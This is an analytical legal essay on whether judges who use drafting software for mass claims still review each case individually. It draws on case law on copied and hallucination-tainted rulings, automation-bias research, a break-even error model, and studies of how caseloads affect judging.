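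The European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights as requiring courts to give reasons. How much a judge must explain depends on the decision. In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), the Court held that judges must properly examine the parties' submissions but need not answer each argument in detail. It limited that rule later that year in *Ruiz Torija v. Spain*, where a tenant facing eviction had argued that the landlord sued too late, and the Spanish appeal court ruled against him without mentioning the argument. The European Court held that the argument needed a specific answer because it would have decided the case if correct, and without an answer it was impossible to tell whether the appeal court had rejected the argument or overlooked it.

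In *Helle v. Finland* (1997), the Strasbourg court held that an appeal court may adopt the lower court's reasoning, but must itself have addressed the essential issues and may not simply endorse the earlier findings. It accepted the adopted reasoning in that case. Some scholars want to go further. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley interprets Article 6 in the light of human dignity and counts "not being heard" among the risks of judicial AI. Her argument concerns software that replaces the judge, so it applies to decision support only where the judge's part has become a formality.

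Under both the German and European tests, the written reasons are evidence of what the judge considered. This works reasonably well for text blocks, because a standard passage about storms doesn't address a crew member's illness, and the omission shows that the judge didn't consider it. It works less well for generated text. A program could find each argument in the file and write a plausible sentence rejecting it, so the judgment would appear to address points that no judge had considered. Better drafting software could therefore make rubber-stamping harder to prove. Biallaß sees a similar problem for judicial supervisors. They could in principle act against a judge who adopts a system's results without reflection, but ChatGPT's prose is so fluent that they will usually be unable to tell which parts of a ruling it wrote.

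### Rulings that judges copied from lawyers

Appeal courts in several countries faced this problem of proof long before generated text, when they had to decide what to do with a judgment that one party's lawyer had largely written. Such a judgment is in one respect a harder case than one drafted by neutral software, because the lawyer wrote the text to win.

In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman sued a North Carolina city for hiring a man instead of her as recreation director. After the trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The federal appeals court distrusted the result, but the US Supreme Court restored it. The Court held that findings a judge adopts word for word are still the judge's own, and that a higher court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. The justices criticised the practice, because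 a lawyer who knows he has won may overreach. But they were reassured that this judge had set out the main findings himself, let the city object at length, and issued a final version that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft.

The copying in Canada was more extensive. A boy had suffered brain damage at birth, and he and his mother sued the hospital, a nurse and three doctors. After a 30-day trial, the judge found all five liable and awarded four million dollars. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that the judge had taken 321 of his 368 paragraphs almost verbatim from the plaintiffs' closing submissions, without attribution. He had written 40 paragraphs in his own words.

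In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013), a trial judge had copied much of his reasons from the plaintiffs' submissions. The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that he had reached his own conclusions. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that view. Canadian law presumes that a judge has acted with integrity and impartiality, and to rebut the presumption a party must show that the copying would convince a reasonable and informed observer that the judge had not engaged with the case or decided it independently. The trial judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' submissions, changed the damages they asked for and stated his final conclusions himself, so the presumption stood.

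BC Injury Law's *"The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying" Discussed by the Supreme Court* reproduces the Court's explanation of why judicial copying matters. The Court's concern was that copied reasons may not reflect the judge's own thinking, not that the judge is claiming credit for someone else's prose, as a student might be. The Court added that putting reasons into her own words helps a judge think through the issues, especially in complex cases with disputed facts. It saw little harm in adopting one side's draft in clear cases.

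In the second half of the judgment, the Supreme Court dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants because the trial judge had made serious errors in his findings. In finding the nurse and the hospital liable, he had overlooked that a faster response would not have saved the child from permanent harm. He had also based his findings against one of the doctors on a misunderstanding of the evidence. The copying may not have caused these errors, since judges who write every word themselves also make mistakes. But the errors show how lenient a test of process can be, because the judge passed it even though most of the defendants he had found liable were not.

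An English appeal court dealt with *Crinion v IG Markets* in the same month. The brokerage firm IG Markets had sued the Crinions, a father and son, over large trading debts and won. According to an email discussion in which Brown (2013) took part, 94 percent of the judgment was copied word for word from the closing submissions of the firm's lawyer. The Crinions challenged the way the judge had produced it. Their lawyers argued that whether a judge has considered a case independently is "of its nature unknowable", so the court must go by the impression the judgment gives (The Irish Times, *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*).

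The Crinions lost because Lord Justice Underhill, though he called the copying "thoroughly bad practice", was satisfied that the judge had assessed the merits for himself. According to the New Law Journal digest *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), a judge may make extensive use of a lawyer's text, even in the reasoning that decides the case. He should acknowledge it, and must make clear that he has considered the other side's arguments and used his own judgment. The Crinions' lawyers had a point about knowledge, but their remedy would not have helped much. If the test is the impression a judgment gives, a judge can pass by paraphrasing, and a careful judge who copies openly may fail.

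Another member of the court, Sir Stephen Sedley, remarked that information technology had made such copying "seductively easy" and its detection "embarrassingly easy". Court software also makes copying easy, but when the court expects judges to use text blocks, finding one in a ruling does not show that the judge failed to examine the case individually.

The Californian case *Campos v. Munoz* (2026) arose from a dispute over a dog called Kyra. A man asked for shared custody and visits, and his former partner's lawyer opposed him with two precedents that did not exist, one of them taken from an article on Reddit. A court commissioner heard both parties under oath, refused the request and told the man's own lawyer to draft the formal order. The lawyer included the invented precedents in the draft, and the commissioner signed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial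 Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) notes that some trial courts commonly ask parties for such drafts.

The appeal court's opinion, which the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints, holds that a judge abuses her discretion if she relies in material part on fictitious cases. The court nevertheless left the order in place because the man had forfeited the objection. His lawyer had drafted the order and had not raised the problem before the commissioner signed it. The other lawyer had to pay $5,000 for defending the fictitious cases on appeal. The judges later added that courts must also verify citations in orders that lawyers draft.

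A California appeal in May 2026, *H.C. v. Contreras*, had the opposite result. A mother sought a protective order against her young son's father, whose side cited a fictitious case. The mother's lawyer "directly and swiftly" pointed out the errors, but the trial judge relied on the case anyway (Volokh, 2026, *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*). The appeal court reversed. Judges in Georgia had already overturned an order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) because its fake citations made a meaningful appeal impossible.

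The commissioner in the dog case may well have reviewed it individually. She questioned both sides, and a different account of the man's contact with Kyra might have changed her mind. But she failed to check the law. The definition of individual review concerns differences in the file, so a judge can satisfy it and still sign a ruling that cites invented precedents.

These decisions give limited support to a court that relies on drafts. The judges who upheld copied rulings could usually point to something outside the text, such as a 30-day trial, changes to the winning side's proposal or an opportunity for the loser to object. A passenger claim that a judge decides on paper from a template may have none of these. In California, the man's lawyer had the draft order before the commissioner signed it, whereas the Lisbon passenger sees her ruling only once it is final.

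### Does it matter whether a clerk or a program wrote the draft?

Law clerks, usually young lawyers, assist judges and in American courts often write the first draft of an opinion. Defenders of court software can fairly ask why a program's draft should be more suspect than a clerk's. In a hypothetical example, four judges each have the file from the Lisbon flight.

| What the judge does | Does the message about the sick crew member change the ruling? |
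|---|---|
| Reads the file and signs a template | Yes, she sees that the template does not fit and changes it |
| Writes fresh text without reading the file | No |
| Signs a clerk's draft without reading the file | Only if the clerk noticed the message |
| Signs a program's draft without reading the file | Only if the program can read the message and uses it |

The judge who used the template has reviewed the case, but the judge who wrote fresh text and the last two judges have not. The last two would have reviewed it if they had read the file, whoever wrote the draft. Under German law, neither a clerk nor a program is the lawful judge, and the passenger has a right to be heard by the person who decides. Signing a clerk's draft without reading the file is therefore as legally flawed as signing a program's.

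It still matters to the passenger whether a clerk or a program prepares the draft. A clerk who prepares it properly has read her letter, so at least one trained lawyer has examined the case. He can notice a fact that nobody told him to look for, and warn the judge that the weather defence looks doubtful. A program such as OLGA can also pass a conflict to the judge, but only on points chosen in advance. The judge can ask a clerk why he left something out. She can check a program's sources, but its draft may not show what the program never looked for.

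Software also differs from a clerk in who controls it. A judge normally supervises her own clerk, whereas a ministry or a company typically builds the software and many judges use it. An error in the program can therefore recur in thousands of rulings, but airlines and claim companies are also more likely to notice a recurring error than a clerk's isolated mistake.

A comparison between clerks and programs is biased toward clerks if it assumes they are always diligent. A tired clerk with forty similar files may copy his last draft, and a good program might extract a booking more reliably than he does. A judge may also know the weaknesses of a program she has used for three years better than those of a clerk who arrived last month. Whether the clerk's draft is safer than the program's has to be measured for each task.

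Nink likens decision support to the opinion of a colleague or a trainee lawyer, provided that the suggestions are expressly non-binding and concern only parts of a decision, such as a summary of a long statement of facts. These limits seem right. A judge who receives a summary still has to work out the result, and she may notice a gap in the summary as she does so. If she receives a complete draft, whether from a clerk or a program, she does not have to work out the result and so lacks that occasion to notice a gap.

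German local court judges, however, usually have no law clerk. Software for passenger claims mostly replaces the judge's own file of old rulings. The process loses a trained reader only if the judge used to read the case file while filling in her template and now leaves that to the program.

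## Why a judge might approve a draft without checking it

Once a program has filled in her template, a judge may approve the draft without opening the case file. Psychologists have studied similar behaviour for decades, though mostly in pilots and machine operators, and describe several reasons a person might approve something she should have corrected. She may trust the system too much, keep a draft simply because it is already there, shift her own figure towards the first number she sees, or stop looking for errors because she rarely finds one. How much these tendencies can affect a judge depends on whether the software proposes the result of the case or only puts her own result into words.

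### Wording a decision and proposing one

*Einsatz von ChatGPT im Justizbereich* (Grabmair, 2023), written for the same parliamentary hearing as Biallaß and Nink's submission, uses a pair of instructions like these to separate two kinds of help a judge could get from a language model. If she asks for a draft order dismissing a claim because the claimant sued too late, she has already decided, and the program only supplies the text. If she asks for a draft judgment that deals with whether the claimant sued too late, she delegates the decision and has to overrule the program in her own mind if she finds its answer wrong.

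If a judge leaves a draft unchanged, it carries out her own decision when the software only words decisions, but the program's decision when the software proposes them. Software that only words decisions does not recommend a result, so she has no recommendation to override. She may still have to correct a flight number or delete a paragraph, but these edits do not require her to give up a conclusion.

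Grabmair considers FRAUKE partly comparable to an instruction that already contains the result. OLGA's case groups and the draft judgments at Erding, by contrast, are proposals. A judge who picks an outcome in FRAUKE out of habit has decided only formally, but she makes that mistake before the software writes any text.

Proposals can also help correct a judge's mistakes. Grabmair notes that a generated text can include points the judge would have missed when writing alone. Software that only words her dismissal will never propose that the passenger should have won. A court that wants this benefit therefore has to accept that its judges will sometimes need to overrule the software.

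The timing of the advice also seems to matter. In two experiments, people judged a series of defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. The decisions were simulated, and a professional judge may be harder to sway, but the result fits the idea that deciding first gives some protection against wrong advice.

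### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice even though she has information that contradicts it. A judge would make this error if OLGA put a buyer's appeal in the wrong case group and she adopted the rejection attached to that group. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. A judge would make this error if a program reported no conflict about the cause of the Lisbon delay and she concluded from this that the parties agreed.

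Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared complacency and automation bias in a simulated process-control task. Participants diagnosed faults with a decision aid that was correct for several rounds. When the aid first failed, one group received a wrong diagnosis and another received none. The experiment didn't involve legal decisions, but accuracy fell in both groups, and it fell much further among people who received wrong advice.

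This suggests that courts should worry more about wrong proposals than about missing warnings, but omission errors could well be more common in court than in the simulator. Participants in the simulator could see when their aid had stopped giving output, and knew they had to work out the diagnosis themselves. When a court program overlooks a text message, it still produces a complete draft, so the judge gets no hint that anything is missing.

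Automation bias can also be classified by what the person knew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of high-stakes decisions, calls the bias weak if someone follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that was within easy reach, and strong if she follows it despite knowing about that evidence. The article likens the weak kind to negligence. In the Lisbon case, a judge who never opens the photograph shows weak bias. A judge who reads the message about the sick crew member, sees that it contradicts the draft and signs anyway shows strong bias. Sending a judge back to the file would help only with weak bias, since a judge with strong bias has already seen the contrary evidence.

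### Keeping the draft that is already there

The presidents of the higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) point out that the default effect influences even people who are sceptical of the system, because once an option has been written out, departing from it feels like effort.

The best-known evidence comes from choices far removed from courts. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82 percent of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, 42 percent when refusal was the default, and 79 percent when neither was preselected. Preselecting donation therefore raised the donation rate by only 3 percentage points, while preselecting refusal lowered it by 37. These figures suggest that a default changes choices most when it differs from what people would otherwise have picked. If judges behaved similarly, drafts would change results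 mostly when they were wrong.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which counts as fairly large. A summary from Columbia Business School converts this to 27 percent for choices between two options, meaning that if people would otherwise split evenly, roughly 63 in 100 choose an option when it is preselected and 37 choose it when the alternative is. But the effect varied widely between studies, and *The Limits of Defaults* describes recent findings as smaller and less consistent than the early ones. Defaults had a larger effect when people took them as a recommendation, and a judge may easily take a draft from her own ministry's software as one.

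The participants in this research were mostly consumers, employees and volunteers, not judges. Many people have no firm preference among pension plans, so they lose little by keeping the preselected one. A judge has to establish a fact, such as whether a plane was late, and the answer is in the file. Unlike someone choosing a pension, she also has a legal duty to decide for herself.

Part of the pressure to approve a draft would be practical rather than psychological. The default effect is the tendency to keep an option even when changing it takes little effort, but a Stuttgart judge who rejects the template for a hopeless appeal may have to set a hearing date, prepare the hearing and write new reasons. This extra work gives her an incentive to find the template acceptable, even if she has no psychological biases.

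### The pull of a first number

Research on anchoring comes closer to the courtroom because its subjects included legal professionals. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich and colleagues (2006) asked experienced German lawyers, including judges, to sentence offenders in written cases after seeing a demand for a particular sentence. In one study the demand came from an irrelevant source, and in another the researchers told participants that it was random. In a third, participants determined the demand by rolling dice that were loaded to total either 3 or 9. Those who rolled a 9 gave sentences averaging about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled a 3, and experience did not reduce the effect.

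In a fourth study, participants who had seen a high demand found it easier to think of arguments against the defendant than those who had seen a low one. Englich and colleagues conclude that anchors work by bringing to mind the arguments that fit them. A proposed dismissal might likewise remind the judge of the arguments for the airline, but this is a guess, since the studies tested numbers and not proposed outcomes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists further vignette experiments in which jurors and professional magistrates showed anchoring and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

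These cases were all hypothetical and presented on paper, with no defendant present and no possibility of appeal. The effect could be larger or smaller in real sentencing. Judges also encounter anchors constantly without software, because prosecutors and claimants name figures.

Anchoring on amounts hardly matters in passenger claims, because the law fixes the sums. The risk is greater in diesel appeals, where the differential damage on a car that cost 30,000 euros can be anything from 1,500 to 4,500 euros. If a template already contained a figure of 3,000 euros, the judge would need a reason to change it, and she might more easily think of reasons to keep it.

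### When errors become rare

A judge who signs 20 drafts a day from a program that is wrong in 8 percent of cases receives more than one faulty draft a day on average. If the program's error rate falls to 0.5 percent, she receives one about every ten working days, and she will probably read the drafts less carefully. Psychologists call this loss of attention complacency, though it may be sensible. After 500 correct drafts in a row, a busy judge has good reason to spend her time elsewhere. But correct drafts in ordinary cases are weak evidence of how the program will handle an unusual one.

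The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte) warn that automation bias is a greater danger where people routinely make many similar decisions. They cite a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Judges handling passenger claims routinely make many similar decisions.

A main finding of Parasuraman and Manzey's review is that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A pilot who is flying by hand while a system monitors the engines is in that position. A judge with forty passenger files, however, usually takes them up one after another. The files still compete for her time, and it is reasonable to suspect that this has a similar effect, but that is an inference. Applying the research to judges is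 also an inference, because much of it comes from aviation and similar control tasks.

The review that the presidents cite has other findings that are more awkward for the courts than the sentence they took from it. Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Yet the presidents' own paper suggests internal guidelines stating that the person handling the case must check the result independently and reject the recommendation if in doubt. Such a rule may be worth having for other reasons, such as making clear who is responsible, but the review's evidence indicates that it will not be enough to make judges check. Instructions could still reduce the bias somewhat, even if they do not prevent it.

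Grabmair expects a similar drift in court. He writes that time pressure and repeated use could create new shortcuts, so that judges adopt proposals with less and less checking. He thinks the problem is smaller when the judge has specified the result in her instruction. Heavy caseloads may also lead judges to take shortcuts without any software, and how far they do affects what one should compare the drafts with.

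### How many errors a judge has to catch

Even if judges overlook many wrong drafts, decision support could reduce the number of wrong rulings, because judges working alone make mistakes too. To see when it would, let s be the share of the program's drafts that are wrong, h the share of rulings that an unaided judge gets wrong, and d the detection rate, which is the share of wrong drafts that the judge catches. Assume for now that she corrects every wrong draft she catches and never turns a correct draft into a wrong ruling.

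The judge misses a share of 1 − d of the wrong drafts. The share of aided rulings that are wrong is therefore s(1 − d), and aided rulings are better on average when

s(1 − d) < h, which is the same as d > 1 − h/s.

Suppose the program gets 8 percent of drafts wrong, and an unaided judge gets 5 percent of rulings wrong. In 1,000 files, there would be 80 wrong drafts with the program and 50 wrong rulings without it. For the program to reduce errors, the judge must catch more than 30 of the 80 wrong drafts, so d, the share she catches, must exceed 37.5 percent. She could miss as many as 49 of the 80 and the court would still make fewer errors than it would without the program.

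If s is smaller than h, the condition holds even when d is zero. A judge who signed every draft unread would then produce fewer wrong rulings than one who read every file. This doesn't make rubber-stamping lawful, but it means critics can't infer that errors rise just because judges stop checking. They also need to know how accurate the program is and how accurate the judges were.

The assumption that review adds no errors is generous to the software. A judge may "correct" a draft that was right, perhaps because she misreads an arrival time. If she spoils a share a of the correct drafts, the condition becomes

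s(1 − d) + (1 − s)a < h.

If *a* is 1 percent and the other numbers stay the same, she adds about nine wrong rulings per 1,000 files, and the detection rate she needs rises from 37.5 to 49 percent.

A bigger difficulty is that d can vary for the same judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) sets out a formal model of judges who receive an algorithm's score for some cases. Each judge has a way of deciding without the score, and the probability that she responds to the score in a given way depends on both the judge and the design of the experiment, such as which cases come with a score. A detection rate measured in a two-week pilot, when everyone knows that errors are being counted, may not last into the third year of use.

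Judges may also catch a smaller share of errors as the program improves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 8 percent of drafts are wrong and judges catch half of the errors, leaving 4 percent of rulings wrong. A new version gets only 5 percent of drafts wrong, but judges check less carefully and catch only a tenth of the errors, raising the share of wrong rulings to 4.5 percent. Nobody has shown that this happens in courts, but a ministry that measured only the accuracy of its software would not notice if it did.

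Few real values for these quantities are available. The official accounts of FRAUKE and OLGA give neither s nor d. For h, *Man and machine* describes research on human judges as far from a direct estimate of their prediction errors, but it cites studies of asylum cases in which outcomes varied extremely between judges even though cases were randomly assigned. Passenger claims leave much less to judgement than asylum cases, so h is probably lower for them. The formula shows which numbers a court would need to collect, but without them it can't show whether any German court has passed the break-even point.

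### A good average can hide bad results in unusual cases

The break-even condition treats all files alike, but the critics worry about a small group of them. The invented example below keeps the earlier totals of 80 wrong drafts and 50 unaided errors in 1,000 files, but divides the files into 950 routine and 50 unusual ones.

| | Routine files | Unusual files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
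| Wrong rulings without software | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong drafts the judge catches | 45 | 6 | 51 |
| Wrong rulings with software | 5 | 24 | 29 |

The judge catches 51 of 80 wrong drafts, or 64 percent, well above the 37.5 percent she needs. Wrong rulings fall from 50 to 29. A court that published these totals could fairly call the program a success.

For people with unusual cases, the number of wrong rulings has doubled from 12 to 24, which is almost half of their files. The program does badly on these cases because nobody designed it for them, and the judge misses its errors because the drafts look like all the others. In routine files, the typical error might be a delay of 40 hours instead of 4, which is easy to spot. For the unusual files alone, the formula gives a much higher threshold. With s at 60 percent and h at 24 percent, the judge, who catches 20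 percent of the wrong drafts, would have to catch more than 60 percent.

The software prevents wrong rulings for 33 people with routine claims but causes them for 12 people with unusual claims. Someone who cares only about the total number of wrong rulings would accept that, and the position isn't absurd. But those 12 people told the court exactly why their cases were different, and each of them has a right to be heard.

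An audit could easily miss the problem. In a random sample of 100 files, about five would be unusual, and two or three of those would have wrong rulings. About one of the other 95 would also have a wrong ruling. The auditor would see roughly three errors, fewer than the five she would expect from unaided judges, and would have too few unusual files to notice a pattern.

### When checking is easier than searching

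The mechanisms above all concern a person who could check a proposal but doesn't. Defenders of the software can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that people check more when it takes less effort. Grabmair quotes the AI entrepreneur Richard Socher, who recommends generative AI for things that take a long time to create and very little time to verify. For example, a clerk might need an hour to compile a table of dates from a long file, while a judge can compare an entry with its source in seconds.

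Links like those in OLGA should therefore raise the detection rate, at least for facts the program has copied wrongly. Suppose a draft in a passenger claim relies on five facts, each linked to its source page. Opening all five links might take a minute, while finding the same facts in the file might take twelve. A judge who doesn't have time to search the file may still have time to open the links. She might then check these facts more reliably than an unaided colleague who copies them by hand at the end of the day.

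Links are less helpful for checking completeness, which Grabmair also expects judges to verify, though a link may happen to lead the judge to a fact the draft omits. If the program measures the distance to Madrid and links to the booking, the judge who opens it will probably see the onward flight to Málaga on the same page. In the Lisbon case, a link for the storm would take her to the airline's defence but wouldn't show her the passenger's photograph, which is in a different document.

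Links also help only if the judge opens them. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2026) reviews research on whether explanations make people less prone to automation bias. Explanations often made a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate, but more effort spent on verification did reduce complacency towards wrong recommendations. Source links beneath a draft could have either effect, since they encourage the judge to verify each fact but also make the draft look already verified.

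## What heavy caseloads do to judging without automation

Decision support should be compared with a hurried judge working without it, because a court that rejects the software still has the same files to decide. The judge's error rate, h in the break-even condition, probably rises with the caseload. If it rises a lot, the critics are right that volume endangers individual review, but software can also make more errors and still do better than the judge.

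The effect of workload on judging is hard to measure. If busy courts overturn fewer rulings than quiet ones, the reason may be that they receive weaker appeals. The most useful studies therefore rely on events that changed judges' workload for reasons unrelated to the cases under study.

### One-line decisions and a flood of appeals

The US Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, hears appeals from immigration judges' rulings on deportation and asylum. In February 2002 the attorney general promised to clear its backlog of some 56,000 cases. A month later the Board extended a streamlined procedure to most of its work. One member, instead of three, normally decided each appeal and could affirm a ruling without writing an opinion. An order of this kind is little more than a standard sentence. Under the Board's rules, it means that the Board approves the result but not necessarily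 the reasoning, and that any errors in the ruling did not affect the result.

The Board doubled its output almost at once, according to *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011). This doesn't prove that its members read less carefully, because 200 files with one reader each take fewer readings than 100 files with three. But each appellant lost two of three readers, and more than half of the decisions came without an explanation, so nobody outside the Board could tell whether a member had examined the whole file before signing the standard sentence.

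The Board now upheld deportation in more of its decisions, and a larger share of the people affected appealed to the federal courts. This shifted part of the work the Board had saved to those courts, mostly to the Second Circuit in New York and the Ninth Circuit in the western states, whose caseloads rose by more than 40 percent. The Board's procedures are in dispute again. The government issued new appeal rules in February 2026, and the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR* (2026) objects that they will harm immigrants, their lawyers and the federal appeal courts.

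Huang used the surge in immigration appeals after 2002 to test how overload affects a court's other cases. He studied civil appeals, such as contract, injury and employment disputes. These came from trial courts that the immigration cases had bypassed, so the surge could affect them only by adding to the appeal courts' workload. He compared the overloaded courts with the other regional appeal courts, which received far fewer immigration cases.

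From 1999 to 2001, the New York court overturned at least part of the ruling in about 10 percent of civil appeals, and the western court in about 13 percent. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, it had lowered both rates by roughly four percentage points. The rates in the comparison courts stayed flat. The drop also appeared when he left out appeals involving people without lawyers and those involving the federal government, whose lawyers might have been busy with immigration work.

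An earlier shortage of judges in New York provided a second test. By spring 1998, five of the court's 13 seats were vacant. Reversals fell as the vacancies built up and recovered after the Senate filled four of them. Both the departures and the appointments increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, so politics is a poor explanation for why reversals fell and then rose.

Only two courts in the study were flooded with cases, so its estimates are less certain than the usual significance tests suggest. Its data also don't identify individual judges. Overworked judges may have looked less closely at cases, but clerks may also have passed on less information, or the courts may have changed their routines.

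Even so, the result is relevant beyond the first premise, because an appeal court starts with a finished ruling, much as a judge with drafting software starts with a finished draft. Upholding the ruling is usually less work than reversing it, since a reversal needs a researched opinion. Under pressure, these courts upheld rulings more often, even without software.

Fewer reversals do not necessarily mean more errors. Huang points out that an appeal court's main advantage over a trial judge is time to think, so a court without that time may be wise to defer to the trial judge. Some of the reversals it would otherwise have made might have replaced correct rulings with wrong ones. Someone would have to reread the cases to find out whether errors increased.

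Howell's working paper *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (2026) examines whether extra judges lead to more reversals, using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeal courts between 1970 and 2024. The text reports an increase in reversals of 0.5 percentage points for each added judge, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.31 to +1.31, which includes both no effect and a considerable one. The paper's results table gives 0.3 points instead, so even the central estimate is unsettled. Only four of the courts had an expansion of four or more judges at once that Howell could use.

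Howell also reproduced the New York pattern using Huang's official case records, but it disappeared when he used a database made up largely of published opinions. Studies of passenger claims that rely on published rulings could miss similar patterns, because German local courts publish only a small share of their rulings.

### What Israeli judges did with more time

The closest parallel to German passenger claims is small claims in Israel. In 2012 the Israeli courts appointed six senior registrars, who can decide minor civil cases, to try out evening hearings. The courts placed them in two of the country's six districts because the court buildings there had parking, shops and security staff nearby, not because of how the judges performed. The appointments cut each judge's civil caseload in those districts by an estimated 14 percent.

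*Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) compared small claims that ended in 2011 with ones that ended in 2014. Small claims are disputes over at most 33,500 shekels. The parties almost never have lawyers, and the courts assign the cases to judges at random. The study left out cases that the new registrars had decided, so the 1,925 cases it analyzed show what the existing judges did.

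| | Two districts with lighter caseloads, 2011 → 2014 | Four other districts, 2011 → 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits | 20% → 42% | 21% → 21% |
| Settled | 38% → 30% | 48% → 49% |
| Ended by summary judgment | 16% → 8% | 7% → 7% |
| Written ruling instead of an oral one | 46% → 66% | 52% → 54% |
| Average length of the judgment | 1.42 → 2.48 pages | 1.62 → 1.50 pages |
| Plaintiff won everything | 9% → 26% | 11% → 10% |
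| Share of the claimed sum recovered | 32% → 47% | 34% → 36% |

With more time, the judges decided more cases themselves and explained their decisions at greater length. Longer rulings are weak evidence of individual review, but the outcomes changed too. The share of plaintiffs who won at least something did not change significantly. The extra time seems mainly to have turned partial wins into full ones, perhaps because judges in a hurry have good reason to press both sides to compromise.

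The effect is surprisingly large. A 14 percent lighter caseload leaves about a sixth more time for each case, and it's hard to see how that alone could double the share of merits rulings. Engel and Weinshall suggest that the judges may have badly wanted to do the job properly and only just lacked the time. Something else may also have changed in the two districts, and with so few districts a statistical test can't rule that out. In a stricter test that allows for similarities within districts, the drop in settlements is no longer significant, but the main results on merits rulings, judgment length and full victories are.

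Engel and Weinshall's study shows that a plaintiff's recovery can depend on how many other people are suing. It does not show that the rulings became more accurate. Engel and Weinshall say that the correct outcomes are unknown, and appeals cannot be used to determine them because the parties appealed in only two cases in the sample.

Heavy caseloads may also hurt some litigants more than others. A follow-up study of the same experiment, *Judging Fast or Slow*, found that lighter caseloads particularly helped female and Arab plaintiffs. One explanation discussed in the study is that judges rely more on implicit biases when rushed. An average error rate for hurried judges would not show this difference.

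### Production targets for disability judges

People denied disability benefits by the U.S. Social Security Administration can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Shumway and Wilson (2022), in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, found that when one of these judges retires, the remaining judges complete 5 percent more cases for six months. The increase alone is weak evidence about errors, because a judge may find the time by working on Saturdays or by skipping part of the medical file.

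The US Social Security Administration has expected each judge to complete 500 to 700 cases a year since 2007, or two to three per working day. GAO, the federal audit office, reported in 2021 that the agency had neither documented how it set this figure nor formally reviewed it since. Judges who spoke to the auditors questioned the figure's basis.

The most notorious high-volume judge was David Daugherty in Huntington, West Virginia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2011 that he had decided 1,284 cases in one fiscal year and refused benefits in four of them. He later pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments from a lawyer whose clients he had approved, so his record is better evidence of corruption than of overwork. Still, he would have ranked among the best judges in the country under a target that counts only completed cases.

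Other judges' rulings also seemed to depend little on the file. The agency searched for judges who awarded or denied benefits in nearly all their cases, according to NBER's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals*. *Achieving Greater Consistency*, a 2013 draft report for ACUS, the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, concluded from judges' sharply different approval rates that they were deciding claims inconsistently. A judge who approves almost everyone can still be right about most people, but differences between files will rarely change her ruling.

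The workload doesn't push every judge the same way, though. NBER reports that approvals at the hearing stage fell from over 70 percent to around 50 percent between 2008 and 2014, while the agency's initial examiners approved roughly as many applicants as before. New judges and new training explain about a third of the fall. The production target was in place throughout, so it can't by itself explain the fall.

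Wide differences between judges prove that some decisions are wrong, since the same applicant cannot both qualify and not qualify. They don't show which decisions are wrong or how many of the errors are due to haste. To find that out, researchers have to check rulings against the right answer, as they have done for default judgments in Los Angeles.

### Payment orders that nobody examines

German civil justice already has a mass procedure in which nobody checks whether the claim is justified. A creditor who wants a fixed sum can apply for a payment order, the *Mahnbescheid*, instead of suing. The application names the debtor, the sum and the ground of the claim, but needs no evidence. A computer at a central court checks the form and produces the order, and a court officer handles applications the computer cannot process. Section 692 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the order to state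 that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money.

What happens next depends on the debtor:

1. The debtor has two weeks to pay or object. An objection is free and needs no reasons, and even a late one counts if the court has not yet issued an enforcement order.
2. If the debtor objects and one side asks for a trial, the case moves to an ordinary court. The creditor must then set out the claim as in any lawsuit, and a judge decides.
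3. If the debtor stays silent, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which has the same effect as a default judgment.
4. The debtor can challenge the enforcement order within another two weeks, which also brings the case before a judge. Otherwise it becomes final.

A claim under this procedure gets even less scrutiny than a default judgment does, but this isn't rubber-stamping, because nobody pretends to have reviewed the claim. The procedure relies on the debtor to object if something is wrong, and it saves judges from reading many undisputed claims.

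A creditor can exploit this by choosing the payment order to avoid a judge who would reject the claim. German law therefore bars the procedure for consumer loans with very high interest. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice also allowed some debtors to resist enforcement of a final order when the lender should have known that a judge who examined the loan contract would not uphold it.

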